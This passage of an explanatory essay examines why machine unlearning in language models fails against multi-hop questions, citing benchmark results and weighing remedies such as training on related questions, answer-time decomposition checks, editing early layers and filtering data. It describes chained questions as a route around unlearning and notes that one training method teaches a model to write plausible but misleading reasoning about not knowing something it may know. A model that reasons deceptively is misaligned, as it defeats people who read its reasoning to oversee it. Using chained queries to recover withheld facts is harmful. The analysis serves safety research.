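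A 39 per cent loss in the model's ability to recall the other fact and combine the two would therefore explain the whole difference. For the task-vector method, the same calculation gives a loss of 11 per cent. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and it doesn't show that such damage occurred.

The benchmark also tests general reasoning, using a collection of difficult tasks called Big-Bench Hard. On the Wikidata-based questions, a method that scrambles the model's representations of the material to be forgotten suppressed chains more than direct questions (33.0 versus 22.0), although Llama kept 99.2 per cent of its original performance on the reasoning tasks. Another method, which evens out the probabilities of the model's most likely words, suppressed chains less than direct questions (11.3 versus 21.0), although Llama kept only 49.9 per cent of its performance. If damage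 to general reasoning were the main explanation, we would expect the second method, not the first, to suppress chains more than direct questions.

This comparison isn't decisive. Qian and colleagues report an overall forget quality of 93.0 for the second method on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with its scores for separate structures, since all of them are lower. Most tasks in Big-Bench Hard also don't require a model to chain facts from memory, so a model could lose that ability and still do well. Choi and colleagues used a better control, testing chains made entirely of facts that the model should have kept. If those chains fail as often as the ones that include a withheld fact, the training has damaged the model's ability to chain facts, and the withheld fact may be intact.

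### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to train on related questions as well as direct ones. Developers can use a language model to write the related questions. *GONE* (2026), another unlearning benchmark, uses one to turn a stored fact into two- and three-hop questions that lead to the answer without containing it. A developer could pair such questions with refusals.

Choi and colleagues point out that all knowledge may be connected through enough hops, and nobody has settled how many hops unlearning should cover. A model trained to refuse every question that depends on the capital of Texas would be of little use to someone planning a trip there. Jin and colleagues found that training on direct questions alone damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and broader training could make the damage worse.

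A model trained on related questions might also learn only a longer list of cues. A developer could check this by training the model to refuse questions about Dallas and Houston, then testing it on El Paso, which wasn't in the training, and Oakland, whose state capital isn't secret. If the model refused only the El Paso question, it would probably have learned to connect refusal with the state it infers from the city.

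Models that reason in writing need a different kind of training example, because they can reconstruct a withheld fact while working towards an answer. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared three ways of training a reasoning model to say "I don't know". A flat refusal within the reasoning scored an average of 0.4818 across measures of forgetting and usefulness. Changing only the final answer scored 0.5597, and training the model on coherent reasoning that ended in uncertainty scored 0.6045. But the last method teaches the model to write plausible reasons for not knowing something it may know, which could mislead anyone who reads its reasoning to find out what it knows.

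Choi and colleagues propose a check at the time of answering instead of more training. Another model splits the user's question into single-step questions, and the model as it was before unlearning answers each one. The system then measures how improbable those answers are under the unlearned model. If any of them is too improbable, the system replies that it doesn't know. This turns an indirect request into direct ones, on which unlearning works better.

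For the Llama model trained to prefer "I don't know", the check reduced the share of forgotten chains with the correct answer ranked first from 90.3 to 6.7 per cent, but it also reduced the share for retained chains from 95.4 to 80.8 per cent. The developer has to keep the original model running, and in practice the system also stores a list of the forgotten facts, so they remain available to anyone who gets past the check.

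Changing the lookup stage intervenes closer to the source of the knowledge, and the measured side effects were small. In the basketball experiment, the model with altered lookup layers kept 99.5 per cent accuracy on other sports and scored 0.613 on a broad test of knowledge, slightly higher than with any other method. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the early layers of Llama 3 made it forget more effectively without affecting neighbouring subjects. But the developer has to find the right layers for each kind of fact, and Hochman and colleagues found that a model can often produce the same answer through a different set of layers.

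Chained questions may also get around a change to a model's early layers. Guo and colleagues changed roughly layers 2 to 8, where the model looks up facts about a subject named in the prompt. The Dallas question doesn't name Texas, and Biran and colleagues' work suggests that the model looks up the second fact in a chain in later layers. Changing the early layers could therefore stop the model from recalling the capital of Texas as the first step in a chain, but not as the second. Two-hop questions about athletes whose sports a model had been trained to forget would be enough to test this.

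Filtering the pretraining data would prevent the model from learning the fact, but it is the most expensive remedy to apply after training, because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Jin and colleagues add that a model may learn one fact from many different passages, and compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. Filtering also removes the fact for users with good reasons to ask. That may be acceptable for a narrow piece of dangerous knowledge, but not for something that thousands of harmless texts rely on.

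Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it. The training data for the model that concealed the user's gender never stated that gender, and the model inferred it from the pattern of the answers. A model could similarly work out that Austin is the capital of Texas from reports about the governor's office and the legislature. If it were deployed with a search engine, like the models Xie and colleagues tested, it could also look the answer up.
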